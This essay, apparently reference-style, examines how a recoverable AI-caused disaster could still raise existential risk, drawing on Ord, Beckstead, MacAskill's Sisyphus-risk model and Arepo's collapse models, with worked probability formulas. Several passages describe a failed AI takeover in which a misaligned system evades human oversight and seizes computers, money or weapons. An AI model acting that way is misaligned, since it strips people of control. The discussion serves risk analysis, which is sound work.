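# How a Recoverable AI Catastrophe Could Still Lead to Existential Catastrophe

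## What makes an AI catastrophe recoverable, and why recovery may not end the danger

Disasters caused by artificial intelligence could vary widely in size. A faulty system might shut a stock exchange for an afternoon, while some researchers fear that a very capable system could escape human control and kill everyone. A recoverable catastrophe falls between these. It kills millions of people or ruins whole economies, but people stop the AI that caused it and the survivors are able to rebuild. It would rank among the worst events in history. People who study threats to humanity as a whole disagree about whether it would also damage the far future, long after the rebuilding.

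### Where the line falls

The vocabulary comes mostly from two philosophers. Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, describes existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the most obvious way to lose that potential, but Ord also counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilization and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives in a terrible form that nobody can change. Nick Bostrom's older definition is similar, covering both premature extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential of intelligent life that began on Earth.

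Both definitions require permanence, so they exclude many disasters that would cause great suffering. Ord excludes "new dark ages", though they would be terrible. According to an entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, a collapse is existential only if it is both global and irreversible.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other permanent destruction of most of humanity's long-term potential. One form is an unrecoverable collapse, in which some people survive but industrial civilization never returns. A recoverable catastrophe is a disaster of national or global scale after which humanity can still regain its technology, its institutions and control of its future.

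In one case from Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), a nuclear war or a pandemic reduces humanity to a small population living at subsistence, and advanced civilization never re-emerges. This is an existential catastrophe even though the species survives. If the survivors' descendants instead rebuilt after three hundred years, the catastrophe would be recoverable, even with the same death toll.

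Greaves also considers a harder case, in which a totalitarian government takes over the world with the help of advanced technology and there is about a 1% chance that anyone will ever overthrow it. The situation is strictly speaking reversible, but she still counts it as an existential catastrophe because nearly all hope is gone. In a variant, powerful AI has made the regime permanent but only the inner circle knows, so everyone else reasonably goes on hoping for a recovery that cannot happen.

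Because of cases like these, Greaves favors a definition based on expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. On that definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it wipes out a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where "large" might mean 90% or 50%. On the 50% threshold, a disaster that humanity could rebuild after would itself be existential if it more than halved the chance of a good future. It is therefore clearer to use "recoverable" to describe what people are still able to do afterwards, and to treat their odds of success as a separate question. Most of the argument about indirect risk concerns smaller drops in the chance of a good future, of a few percentage points. These would not count as existential catastrophes in themselves, but they could matter a great deal if the future is as large as Ord thinks.

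*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies the same kind of distinction to AI, separating "recoverable disruption or catastrophe" from three permanent endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent human disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, with no say over where civilization goes. The number of deaths does not determine which of these has happened, because a large, healthy population could be permanently powerless, and the survivors of a disaster with extraordinary mortality could still be able to recover. Duration does not determine it either. A collapse that lasts for centuries may still be recoverable, and failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. A claim that an outcome is permanent therefore needs a separate explanation of why nobody could restore what was lost.

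Sienicki and Sienicki also write the relationship as a formula. Let *p* be the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of civilization, and *Q* the probability that humanity, given that catastrophe, avoids all three endpoints. Then the probability of both a catastrophe and an existential outcome is *p* × (1 − *Q*). They assign no values to *p* or *Q*, and they point out that the formula does not establish cause. Some of the futures counted in 1 − *Q* would have ended badly even without a disaster. A recoverable disaster adds only the risk beyond that baseline, and claiming that it adds any requires an explanation of how it does so.

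### Disasters that people could rebuild after

The first case is a failed AI takeover. A system with goals its makers did not intend gets around human oversight, gains control of computers, money or weapons, and does enormous harm before people shut it down. The shutdown itself might cause part of the damage if hospitals, banks and food distributors have come to rely on the same machines. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the evidence on possible causes, identifies the unrecoverable version of this scenario as the one researchers link most directly to extinction.

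AI could also speed up dangerous biological research. In the review, ÓhÉigeartaigh describes two ways an engineered pandemic could lead to the collapse of civilization. In a "wildfire" scenario, one or more diseases spread so fast that food, water, power and policing break down. In a "stealth" scenario, a disease with a long incubation period infects most of humanity before anyone notices symptoms. Either could be catastrophic without causing extinction, which would require killing virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, or at least so many that the survivors could not sustain themselves.

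A long failure of power grids or finance would kill people more slowly, through spoiled food, dry taps and unpaid wages. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that AI might turn a local breakdown into a general one, because many essential institutions can fail together if they all depend on the same models or infrastructure. Even so, they note that a financial collapse or a loss of communications falls far short of human extinction.

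A war nearly began by mistake during the Cuban Missile Crisis. On October 27, 1962, an American warship dropped depth charges as warning shots to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The crew had lost radio contact and did not know whether war had started. As Ord tells it, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer consented. That would have been enough on any of the flotilla's other three submarines, but the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, was aboard B-59 and refused. An AI system could cause a similar mistake by reporting an attack that is not under way, and an automated chain of command might have no one in Arkhipov's position to refuse.

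If the war that followed were nuclear, it could kill more than five billion people, according to one estimate ÓhÉigeartaigh reports for a war between Russia and the United States. Most of those deaths would come from crop failure as smoke blocked the sun, though other modelers expect much less smoke. The review concludes that nuclear war would probably not cause extinction directly, but would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats.

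### Risk factors and the time of perils

That last judgment is an example of what Ord calls an existential risk factor, something that raises the probability of existential catastrophe without itself being one. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (2020), he illustrated the idea by asking how much total existential risk would fall if war between great powers were ruled out for the next hundred years. He guessed about a tenth. Since he put the total risk for the century at one in six, it would fall by more than one percentage point. That is far more than the risk from asteroids, even though a great-power war might not itself do permanent damage. Because risk factors overlap, their sizes do not add up to the total risk.

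Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, apply the concept of an existential risk factor to AI well short of human-level intelligence. They argue that the perception of an AI arms race between states could discourage cooperation and safety precautions and make armed conflict more likely. They consider the ordinary spread of AI, without a disaster. A disaster that intensified the same rivalries would be the same type of risk factor, and presumably a stronger one.

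Ord is wary of the idea because almost any good cause can claim to reduce some risk factor, and attention could drift away from the dangers that few people work on. He also doubts stories of "double catastrophes". If two independent events each have a one-in-a-hundred chance, the chance of both is only one in ten thousand. Even a real link between them may add little risk. Suppose there is a one-in-twenty chance of extreme climate change, which would make extinction by a natural pandemic ten times likelier. Ord puts the baseline risk of such an extinction at about one in 10,000 per century, so the link adds less than one in 20,000.

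This objection is weaker for AI disasters. If the question is what happens after the disaster, its improbability is no longer relevant, though it still matters for deciding how much to spend on prevention. An AI disaster would also most plausibly raise the existential risk from advanced AI itself, which Ord already estimates at one in ten for the century. Raising that risk by a tenth, from 10% to 11%, would add one percentage point to total existential risk.

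The usual reason for thinking that survivors would face later danger is that humanity is living through a time of perils, the period in which it can destroy itself but has not yet made itself secure. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* traces the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit. Sagan imagined many planets whose inhabitants suddenly acquire world-altering technology, after which some learn to limit its use and others perish. Ord dates the start of our own perils to the first atomic bomb, when the risk humanity posed to itself first exceeded the risk from nature. Carl Shulman, a researcher quoted in another EA Forum entry, thinks the risk could approach zero within a few centuries, partly because wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters. If that is right, humanity's long-term survival depends mostly on getting through this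 period, and a disaster that prolongs it or forces humanity to repeat it adds risk even if everything lost is eventually rebuilt. The philosopher William MacAskill calls the added risk from having to repeat the period Sisyphus risk.

### The dispute over recovery

Some people think a disaster short of extinction would matter little in the long run. They hold that the far future is enormously valuable, and make the empirical claim that humanity would eventually recover from any disaster that left survivors, with about the same prospects as before. They conclude that work to protect the far future should go almost entirely into preventing extinction.

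Nick Beckstead, then at the Open Philanthropy Project, disputed this view in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015). He associated it with the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and parts of the effective altruism movement. He accepted its premise about the value of the future but challenged its claim about recovery. He called a disaster that kills hundreds of millions a level 1 event and extinction a level 2 event, and argued for a "dual focus" on both.

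Beckstead thought a level 1 event much more likely than extinction for almost every danger he knew of. A pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, for example, is easier to imagine than one that kills everybody. He thought full recovery from a level 1 event was significantly more probable than not, but he saw some chance, though a highly uncertain one, that it would fail. Multiplying the probability of a level 1 event by the probability of failing to recover gives a threat to the long-run future that he put in the "same rough ballpark" as the threat from extinction. He gave no figures, but if level 1 disasters were twenty times as likely as extinction, a one-in-twenty chance of never fully recovering would make the two threats equal.

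The argument therefore depends on the chance that recovery fails. Beckstead's reasons for thinking it might fail are mostly about how little we know. The scientific, economic and social progress of the past few centuries has no parallel in history, and scholars disagree about what caused it. David Christian, one of the historians Beckstead consulted, thought some form of industrialization was bound to come once a species could pass enough knowledge between generations. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thought it needed an unusual scientific culture that arose in Europe and might never have arisen elsewhere.

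Past disasters are also a poor guide to how a modern society would fare. By Beckstead's figures, the 1918 influenza and the two world wars each killed at most about 5% of the world's population. The Black Death killed between 17% and 45%, but it struck before rapid progress had begun. A reader, Colin Rust, commented that historians usually credit the Black Death with improving the lives of surviving peasants in Western Europe. Beckstead replied that this could be true and still be little evidence of how a similar shock would affect a modern society.

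Beckstead compares humanity to someone who has little experience with saplings, doesn't understand how they work, and badly wants this one to become a great redwood. If the sapling loses 40% of its branches, or goes without water for 20% longer than it ever has before, it may well survive, but the caretaker shouldn't be confident that it will grow as tall as it would have otherwise. The analogy is a good reply to anyone who is sure that recovery would be complete. It is much weaker as evidence that recovery would fail, and it doesn't help estimate the odds. An experienced gardener expects most pruned saplings to do fine, and Beckstead shows only that nobody has comparable experience with civilizations.

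Beckstead names specific mechanisms. Skilled scientists and good research institutions are concentrated in a few regions, so a disaster there could stall science for decades or longer. Meanwhile, another catastrophe might strike, fossil fuels might run out before anyone had replaced them, or an authoritarian regime might take power and use technology to make itself permanent. Social progress could also stall or reverse, which might let a culture hostile to openness and tolerance dominate the world, or bring back frequent war between states with more destructive weapons. Less capable people in a more violent world might make irreversible mistakes with new technology. Beckstead also considers ways a disaster could help, such as by warning people to prepare for something worse, but judges without a full argument that the harms outweigh the benefits.

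Beckstead writes that AI is the one area where extinction may be about as likely as a lesser global catastrophe. He quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who reasons that some people would survive a nuclear war or a plague in bunkers and other refuges, but a hostile superintelligence could go looking for them. Shulman, commenting under the post, agreed with its general thrust, but for AI he distinguished the extinction of humans from the extinction of technological civilization. He thought an AI catastrophe was substantially more likely to end humanity than to end technological civilization. The AI systems would still be there, running a civilization of their own, and the long-run loss would come from that civilization being worth much less than the one humans might have built, or from its failing to survive as well.

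On this view, a successful takeover may leave nothing to rebuild from. But this exception affects only one of the two factors Beckstead multiplies, the likelihood of extinction relative to lesser disasters. The other is the chance that recovery goes wrong once people have survived and stopped the machines. His reasons for thinking it could go wrong apply to an AI disaster as much as to a plague, and one applies more strongly. His example of an irrevocable mistake is a misaligned superintelligence built by less thoughtful scientists, in a violent world, under an authoritarian government. People who had just been through an AI disaster might well be in that position, with much of the knowledge needed to try again.

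A recoverable AI disaster could therefore lead to an existential one in several ways. It could weaken the institutions that manage other risks, set great powers against each other and speed up their race for AI, or give governments emergency powers that they never hand back. If civilization collapsed, the survivors might lack the fuel and metals to industrialize again, or might rebuild with worse values. They might also make a second, hurried attempt at advanced AI. On the other hand, the disaster might frighten people into taking more care.

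## How to calculate the existential risk that a recoverable disaster adds

The existential risk that a disaster adds is the probability that humanity loses its long-term potential if the disaster happens, minus the probability that humanity loses it without the disaster. Nobody can observe either probability, but writing out the arithmetic shows which guesses matter most and when a terrible disaster would reduce existential risk.

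### Ord's measure of a risk factor

Ord took his method from global health. Researchers who study the world's burden of disease divide ill health by cause, such as cancer or heart attacks, but they also ask how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked. Ord asks the same kind of question about existential risk. He takes a risk factor at its present level, imagines it at the lowest level it could reach, and estimates how far total existential risk would fall. With X standing for an existential catastrophe, and the vertical bar for "given", the factor's contribution is:

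Pr(X | factor at its present level) − Pr(X | factor at its minimum)

For great-power war, Ord's guess of a tenth is a fall from about 16.7% to about 15%.

The difference can also be negative, because a disaster that frightened people into much greater care could lower the probability of an existential catastrophe. The reference entry *existential risk factor* calls a factor that lowers this probability an existential security factor. Ord's examples, collected in *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, include peace between great powers and strong institutions for avoiding existential risk. He expects many global catastrophes to be risk factors, because they could leave humanity more vulnerable to later threats.

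*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* gives a looser definition, on which Y is a risk factor for X if Pr(X | Y) is greater than Pr(X). This is true exactly when Pr(Y | X) is greater than Pr(Y), so the relation is symmetric and doesn't show what causes what. Suppose that some worlds are reckless, with companies and governments racing ahead on unsafe AI. Those worlds would be more likely to have an AI disaster and also more likely to have an existential catastrophe later. Existential catastrophe would then be more common among worlds that had a disaster, even if the disasters had no lasting effect. Ord wants the effect of changing the factor alone, so the right comparison is between the same world with and without the disaster.

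That comparison is hard to make for events with little or no precedent. One approach is to split the effect into pathways and estimate each step. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022) does this for war. It puts the probability that fighting between great powers will lead to an existential catastrophe this century at between 1% and 2%. Poppinfresh had studied the subject for the charity adviser Founders Pledge. Ord's single guess was a little under two percentage points over a century. The agreement only weakly supports either figure, because poppinfresh knew Ord's work, expected more research to change some of the probabilities by a factor of ten, and left out the effects of tension without war since their overall direction was unclear.

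### MacAskill's model of a second run

MacAskill thinks civilization would very probably recover even from an extreme disaster. Sisyphus risk arises because people would then have to rebuild industry, develop advanced AI and face the alignment problem again, the problem of making a powerful AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

In his model, the first run lasts from now until humanity is robustly secure, with stable, aligned superintelligence and reasonably good global governance. Let *p* be the probability of an existential catastrophe during this run. If humanity avoids one, *q* is the probability of a catastrophic setback, a disaster that sets technology back at least a hundred years. Civilization then recovers and enters a second run, with a probability *p₂* of existential catastrophe.

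Humanity can therefore fail in the first run, with probability *p*. Or it can survive the first run (1 − *p*), suffer a setback (*q*) and fail in the second (*p₂*). The total is:

P = p + (1 − p) × q × p₂

The part of the formula after the plus sign is Sisyphus risk. If the second run is as dangerous as the first and *p* is small, Sisyphus risk is roughly *q* × *p*. With a 10% risk of AI takeover (*p*) and a 10% chance of a later setback (*q*), it would add about one percentage point to the total existential risk.

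MacAskill also tries Ord's figure for the century, rounded to 17%, with the same 10% chance of a setback. The added risk is 0.83 × 0.1 × 0.17, or about 1.4 points, which raises the total to about 18.4%. This is a modest increase overall, but the increase for a particular danger can be large. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1%. If there were a 5% chance that a nuclear war after the arrival of advanced AI caused a catastrophic setback, and the second run carried a 10% risk, this would add 0.5 points, bringing the risk from nuclear war to 0.6%, six times Ord's figure. For engineered pandemics, which Ord puts at about 3.3%, a 10% chance of a setback and a 10% second-run risk would add a full point.

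The inputs are all rough. Ord offers his numbers as best guesses at the right order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that it is unclear whether his one in ten for AI includes a slow transfer of power to AI systems, or people deliberately misusing them. The estimates are also several years old. Ord (2024), in *precipice revisited*, judged that the risk of nuclear war had risen since he wrote the book, because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race.

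*A critique of The Precipice*, which four people wrote for a training exercise in finding weaknesses in well-known arguments, praises Ord's mathematics for combining risks but objects to his reliance on personal judgment. The four saw no evidence that forecasting is useful more than about five years ahead, and they disagreed about whether unreliable numbers are better than none. This problem is worse for Sisyphus risk, which is calculated by multiplying several such guesses. If *q* and *p₂* are each too high by a factor of three, the result is too high by a factor of nine.

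MacAskill suspects that his simple examples understate the problem. He expects a second attempt to be riskier because he thinks present society is on track to handle AI unusually well, though he calls that a low bar. With a first-run risk of 5%, a second-run risk of 20% and a 10% chance of a setback, Sisyphus risk is about 2%, which is 40% as large as the original AI risk.

One objection is that *q* must be tiny, because an aligned superintelligence would prevent wars and pandemics. MacAskill replies that the transition could be slow and messy, with several rival powers controlling very capable systems and no trusted system able to override them. An engineered pandemic could come before anyone had built adequate defenses. He also imagines a slower route, in which frightened societies ban advanced AI while birth rates fall for centuries, until the population is only a few hundred million and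 can no longer make advanced chips. One commenter doubted this scenario because groups that had more children would eventually replace the others.

Another commenter thought 10% was too high for a different reason. A pandemic can't kill robots, robots don't need farms, and a small number of AI systems could preserve expertise in almost every field. If that is right, disease may no longer cause a dangerous setback once machines can maintain themselves. The objection is weaker for a failed AI takeover, because people may have shut down or destroyed the systems that would have helped them rebuild.

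The hundred-year threshold also leaves out some disasters that matter. A commenter suggested that losing even ten years could mean repeating much of the time of perils. MacAskill agreed that shorter setbacks seem important, and suggested that a simple model could define a setback by whether it destroys every aligned superintelligence. Under that definition, a civilization might keep its electricity, hospitals and universities and still have to face the most dangerous step again.

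### Repeated setbacks, and which risk to reduce

Nothing guarantees that there would be only one setback. To allow for any number, MacAskill assumes that every run has the same *p* and *q*. Let *E* be the probability that humanity eventually suffers an existential catastrophe, counting from the start of a run. It can happen in the current run, with probability *p*. Otherwise, with probability (1 − *p*) × *q*, humanity survives but suffers a setback and is back at the start, where the eventual probability is again *E*. So:

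E = p + (1 − p) × q × E

E = p / (1 − (1 − p) × q)

With *p* at 17% and *q* at 10%, *E* is about 18.5%, only slightly more than the 18.4% from a single setback. With *q* at 50%, it rises to about 29%. As *q* approaches 1, so does *E*, because a civilization that keeps repeating a dangerous passage will eventually fail.

The formula can also help decide whether to work on preventing existential catastrophe directly or on preventing setbacks. A small cut to *q* does more good than a cut of the same number of percentage points to *p* only if *p* × (1 − *p*) is greater than 1 − *q*. If *p* is 10%, *q* would have to be above 91%, and even if *p* is 50%, *q* would have to be above 75%. For ordinary values, reducing *p* is better because it makes every run safer, while reducing *q* only makes extra runs less likely. With both at 10%, cutting *p* by one percentage point lowers the total existential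 risk about ten times as much as cutting *q* by one point.

This comparison uses equal cuts in percentage points, which may not be how prevention works. A commenter suggested comparing proportional cuts, since doubling the effort on a problem might remove a certain fraction of the risk. With the same formula, a given proportional cut in *q* does more good than one in *p* if *q* is greater than 1 / (2 − *p*). When *p* is 17%, the threshold falls from about 86% to about 55%. That is still far above the 10% for *q* in MacAskill's main examples, so in his model the direct risk remains the better target unless setbacks are much easier to prevent.

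### When the disaster comes before superintelligence

In MacAskill's model, the setback happens after humanity has survived the arrival of superintelligence. A disaster caused by less capable AI would come earlier, while most of the danger from advanced AI still lay ahead. Adding Sisyphus risk to the full first-run risk would then exaggerate the harm, because the survivors would face the second run instead of the rest of the first.

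The formula for this case is this reference's own. Let *d* be the probability of the disaster, *r* the probability that civilization recovers from it, *p₁* the existential risk that lay ahead without the disaster, and *p₂* the risk facing a civilization that has recovered. Without the disaster, the risk is *p₁*. With it, humanity can lose its future by never recovering (1 − *r*), or by recovering and then failing later (*r* × *p₂*). The change in total existential risk is therefore:

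d × [(1 − r) + r × p₂ − p₁]

This is Ord's measure applied to the disaster, with no disaster as the minimum. The term (1 − *r*) + *r* × *p₂* corresponds to 1 − *Q* in the formula of Sienicki and Sienicki, and subtracting *p₁* removes the baseline.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of the disaster and a 97% chance of recovery, and that existential risk would be 15% without the disaster and 25% in the second run. If the disaster happens, total risk is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.25, or about 27%, which is about 12 percentage points higher than without it. Since the disaster has a 10% chance of happening, it adds about 1.2 points to existential risk as estimated today. People living just after the disaster would face the full 12-point increase.

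The expression in brackets equals (1 − *r*) × (1 − *p₁*) + *r* × (*p₂* − *p₁*), which separates the two sources of harm. In the example, the chance of never recovering adds about 0.26 points, and the higher risk in the second attempt adds about 0.97. Nearly four fifths of the total therefore comes from the assumption that the second attempt would be more dangerous than the first.

The formula can also give a negative result. With the other figures unchanged, a disaster lowers total existential risk if the second-run risk is below about 12.4%, because that is where the safer second run exactly makes up for the 3% chance of never recovering. The effect in percentage points, for a 10% chance of the disaster and a 15% risk without it, is:

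| Risk in the second run | 99% chance of recovery | 97% chance of recovery | 90% chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| 10% | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| 15% | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| 25% | +1.1 | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| 35% | +2.1 | +2.2 | +2.7 |

Lowering the chance of recovery from 99% to 97% barely changes the answer, but raising the second-run risk from 10% to 25% reverses its sign. Survivors might be poorer and less well governed, which would raise that risk, or more careful, which would lower it. Anyone who is confident that a recoverable disaster would be bad for the far future has to be fairly confident about which effect would be larger, or think recovery is much less likely than in the example.

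The added risk also depends on when the disaster happens. If humanity had already made itself secure, *p₁* would be close to zero because almost no risk would lie ahead. The same disaster, with the same chance of recovery and the same second run, would then add about 27 percentage points of existential risk instead of 12. One commenter on MacAskill's model similarly argued that a world that has nearly finished the time of perils is worth more than one that has just begun it, so protecting it from setbacks is more important.

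Both *p₁* and *p₂* have to cover the whole period until humanity is secure. Ord's estimates cover only the next hundred years, so using them here could be misleading. A disaster that delayed advanced AI by two centuries would move most of this century's AI risk to a later century, where a hundred-year estimate would not count it.

The delay itself probably adds little risk from natural threats. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord notes that our species has survived for roughly 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion. He concludes that the natural risk is below one in 2,000 per century. Even ten centuries of reduced civilization would therefore add less than half a percentage point of natural extinction risk, provided the survivors were no more vulnerable than their ancestors. This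 estimate doesn't extend to human-made risks, because surviving for a long time before those technologies existed is little evidence of how dangerous they are.

*p₁* should be the risk that the worlds where the disaster happens would have faced without it, and those worlds may be more reckless than average. If so, the disaster could reduce existential risk by interrupting a very dangerous course, even if the survivors go on to do a mediocre job. Suppose these worlds would have faced a 30% risk without the disaster. With a 97% chance of recovery and a 25% risk in the second run, their risk would fall to about 27%, and a 10% chance of the disaster would lower total risk by about 0.3 percentage points.

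### Risk that is uncertain rather than chancy

A commenter on MacAskill's model raised an objection that applies to any calculation in which humanity has already survived one run. Suppose a trick coin has either two heads or two tails, and you don't know which. Like a fair coin, it has a one-half chance of landing heads on the first toss. But if it does land heads, it has no chance of tails on the next toss, while a fair coin still has a one-half chance. Aligning a superintelligence could be like tossing the trick coin, because nobody knows yet whether ordinary methods with enough data will work. If humanity succeeded once, the methods people used must be able to solve the problem, and a second civilization could presumably solve it too.

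Most real beliefs lie somewhere between the two coins. Write θ for the true risk of a run, and suppose that people are unsure what θ is but that it stays the same in both runs. Humanity survives the first run with probability 1 − θ, so high values of θ are less likely among the worlds that get as far as a second. Taking averages (written E[ ]) over everything that θ might be, the risk in the second run after surviving the first is:

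E[θ(1 − θ)] / E[1 − θ]

The second-run risk is never higher than the average first-run risk. It is lower by the variance of θ (how spread out its possible values are) divided by the probability of surviving the first run. If people know θ exactly, the variance is zero and the second run is as dangerous as the first. If θ must be either 0 or 1, the second-run risk is zero.

A Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe the cases in between. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its average is *a* / (*a* + *b*). A larger *a* + *b* concentrates the belief more tightly around that average. After one survived run, the expected risk of the next falls to *a* / (*a* + *b* + 1).

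If the average first-run risk is 17% and *a* + *b* is 100, meaning people are fairly sure of the figure, the second-run risk is 16.8%. If *a* + *b* is 10, it is 15.5%. If *a* + *b* is 1, most of the probability lies near 0 and near 1, and the second-run risk is only 8.5%. MacAskill's extra 1.4 percentage points would then shrink to about 0.7. The correction grows with each run that humanity survives, so his formula for repeated setbacks, which keeps *p* constant, is too pessimistic for any risk of this kind.

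The second-run calculation avoids a well-known worry about learning from survival, which Ord also discussed in the interview. If thousands of planets all face a high risk, the inhabitants of the few that survive will look back and conclude that the risk was low. The calculation doesn't rely on the survivors' reasoning. People can do it in advance, from all the ways the first run might go, taking into account that the most dangerous possibilities produce fewer second runs.

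MacAskill accepted the objection, but thought it applied to more than setbacks. If takeover is nearly certain or nearly impossible whatever anyone does, then alignment work today is also less valuable than the average risk suggests. He also concluded that the risk from engineered pandemics is more like a fair coin, so surviving it once is less reassuring. A commenter replied that a world where takeover is very unlikely still deserves attention, since all the other global dangers would then matter most.

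The value of θ would probably also change. The technical difficulty of alignment might carry over from one civilization to the next, but the companies, governments and rivalries would be different. The discount is largest if technical difficulty explains most of the risk, and smaller if success depends mainly on who is in charge.

The discount doesn't apply to a disaster that comes before superintelligence, because people haven't yet survived a first run to learn from. A failed takeover is evidence of higher risk, since it shows that a powerful AI system did try to seize control. Suppose people think the chance of an attempt is one in five, with a Beta belief of *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, and the chance that an attempt succeeds is one in two, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. The combined risk is 10%. If they see no attempt in a whole run, the chance of an attempt in the next one falls to one in six and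 the combined risk to 8.3%.

Now suppose a takeover attempt fails. The expected chance of another attempt rises to one in three. If people learn nothing about their ability to stop one, the combined risk rises to 16.7%. If they also count their victory as evidence that they can win, the chance that an attempt succeeds falls to one in three, and the combined risk is 11.1%. This is still slightly higher than before the failed attempt, because the increased chance of another attempt outweighs the reduced chance that it succeeds.

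A disaster can give survivors good reason to think AI is more dangerous than they had believed without making it more dangerous. Such evidence should raise the estimate of the risk without the disaster as well as the estimate for the second run. If a failed takeover shows that the risk was 25% all along, and the second run would also carry a 25% risk, then the disaster adds risk only through the chance that civilization fails to recover. With a 10% chance of the disaster and a 97% chance of recovery, that adds about 0.2 percentage points.

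### Arepo's models of repeated collapse

MacAskill's formula for repeated setbacks has only three outcomes per run, and it does not model the recovery after a setback. Arepo, an EA Forum writer, had earlier built more detailed models in which a civilization moves between stages: survival after a collapse, preindustrial life, industry, the time of perils, settlements on more than one planet, and settlements around more than one star. Extinction is a separate end state. Each model is a Markov chain, a set of probabilities for moving from any stage to the others. Arepo counts reaching other stars as success, because a civilization that regains modern technology may still collapse again before it is secure.

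In the simplest version, the cyclical model, the probabilities don't change with the number of past collapses. People who return to the time of perils therefore have the same prospects as the first civilization did. A collapse then adds existential risk only through the chance that people never return, as in the net-effect formula when the second time of perils is no more dangerous than the first.

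Arepo finds that assumption implausible. In the decay model, the chances of success can change with each collapse. They could get worse because earlier civilizations had used up the most accessible resources, or better for a while because people had become more cautious. If the chances fall quickly, humanity has a limited number of attempts, and improving each later civilization's prospects may matter more than speeding up its recovery. A nuclear war that destroyed materials would then be worse than a pandemic that left them behind. If the chances fall slowly and each attempt is unlikely to succeed, humanity might need many attempts, and a small but long-lasting harm could add up over all of them.

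A third version, the perils-focused model, follows progress through the time of perils year by year, so it can include disasters too small to end a civilization. Arepo gives the example of an economic depression that sets progress back ten years. If the risk of a collapse is 0.2% a year, ten more years of exposure reduce the chance of getting through without one by about 2%. If a collapse would cut the chances of eventual success by 20%, the depression lowers the expected value of the future by about 0.4%. On those assumptions, a recoverable AI disaster that set progress back several decades without ending civilization would do several times as much damage through delay alone.

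Arepo published these ideas as calculators so that people could enter their own probabilities and argue about the inputs. MacAskill's first-run model fits the same structure if, as Arepo suggested, we read "multiplanetary" as "after the arrival of advanced AI". Arepo guessed that, under some plausible assumptions, the expected loss from a non-extinction catastrophe would be comparable to that from extinction.

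A reader, Vasco, objected that extinction without advanced AI was astronomically unlikely, and that a second catastrophe following a first was improbable enough to ignore. Arepo replied that a collapse could matter even if it had almost no chance of killing everyone directly, because it might leave people for centuries with dangerous biotechnology but without the cheap energy and materials needed to settle other planets. The calculators can't resolve this dispute because Vasco and Arepo disagree about which probabilities to enter.

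## How a disaster weakens the institutions that manage later risks

Much of humanity's protection against global catastrophe comes from laboratories that watch for new diseases, inspectors who count warheads, engineers who keep power grids running, and the governments that fund them. A recoverable disaster might leave these institutions in place but less able to do their work. A later pandemic, war or AI failure that they would once have contained would then be more likely to become an existential catastrophe.

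### From one disaster to the next

A disaster can kill experts, or scatter them to places and jobs where their knowledge is of little use. Aassve, Alfani and colleagues write in *Epidemics and Trust* that hospitals in Europe and the United States were badly short of staff during the 1918 influenza pandemic, partly because doctors and nurses were serving in the First World War.

Public money and attention also run short. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, points out that Covid took up so much of the United Kingdom's government, medicine and science that at its peak the health system had little capacity left for anything else. Repeated disasters can cause "disaster fatigue", in which people give up and institutions stop making good use of their remaining resources. Some of the harm appears decades later. *The impact of pandemics*, a study of the 1918 influenza in Italy, cites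 research by Douglas Almond, who found that children born around 1918 later did worse in education or income, and attributed this to infections during pregnancy.

Rebuilding needs parts and materials, and their makers may depend on each other in ways nobody has noticed. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* gives the example of car makers that thought they had protected themselves by buying metallic paint from several suppliers. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, they discovered that all the suppliers got their pigment from one factory, which had shut down. International agreements may also fail if governments with emergencies at home stop sending inspectors abroad or sharing data on new diseases, although disasters have sometimes led to new treaties.

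Finally, people who think their government handled one disaster badly may lose trust in it and ignore its instructions in the next, which makes that response worse and gives them more reason for distrust. *Young people trust governments less after exposure to an epidemic* (Aksoy, Eichengreen and Saka, 2020) warns of such a self-reinforcing spiral.

### Theories of accumulating weakness

A weaker response to the next hazard is still far from an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, tries to explain how one could lead to the other. She contrasts the familiar picture of a sudden AI takeover, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, with an accumulative hypothesis. In the second, many smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually reduce society's ability to absorb shocks, until an event that a healthier society would have survived causes an unrecoverable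 collapse.

Her illustration is a scenario set in 2040 called the "perfect storm MISTER", after its elements: manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack infrastructure, and small laboratories design pathogens with AI. Governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots follow, and people who already distrust each other and their governments resist attempts to restore order. Countries busy with their own crises fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow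 into larger wars.

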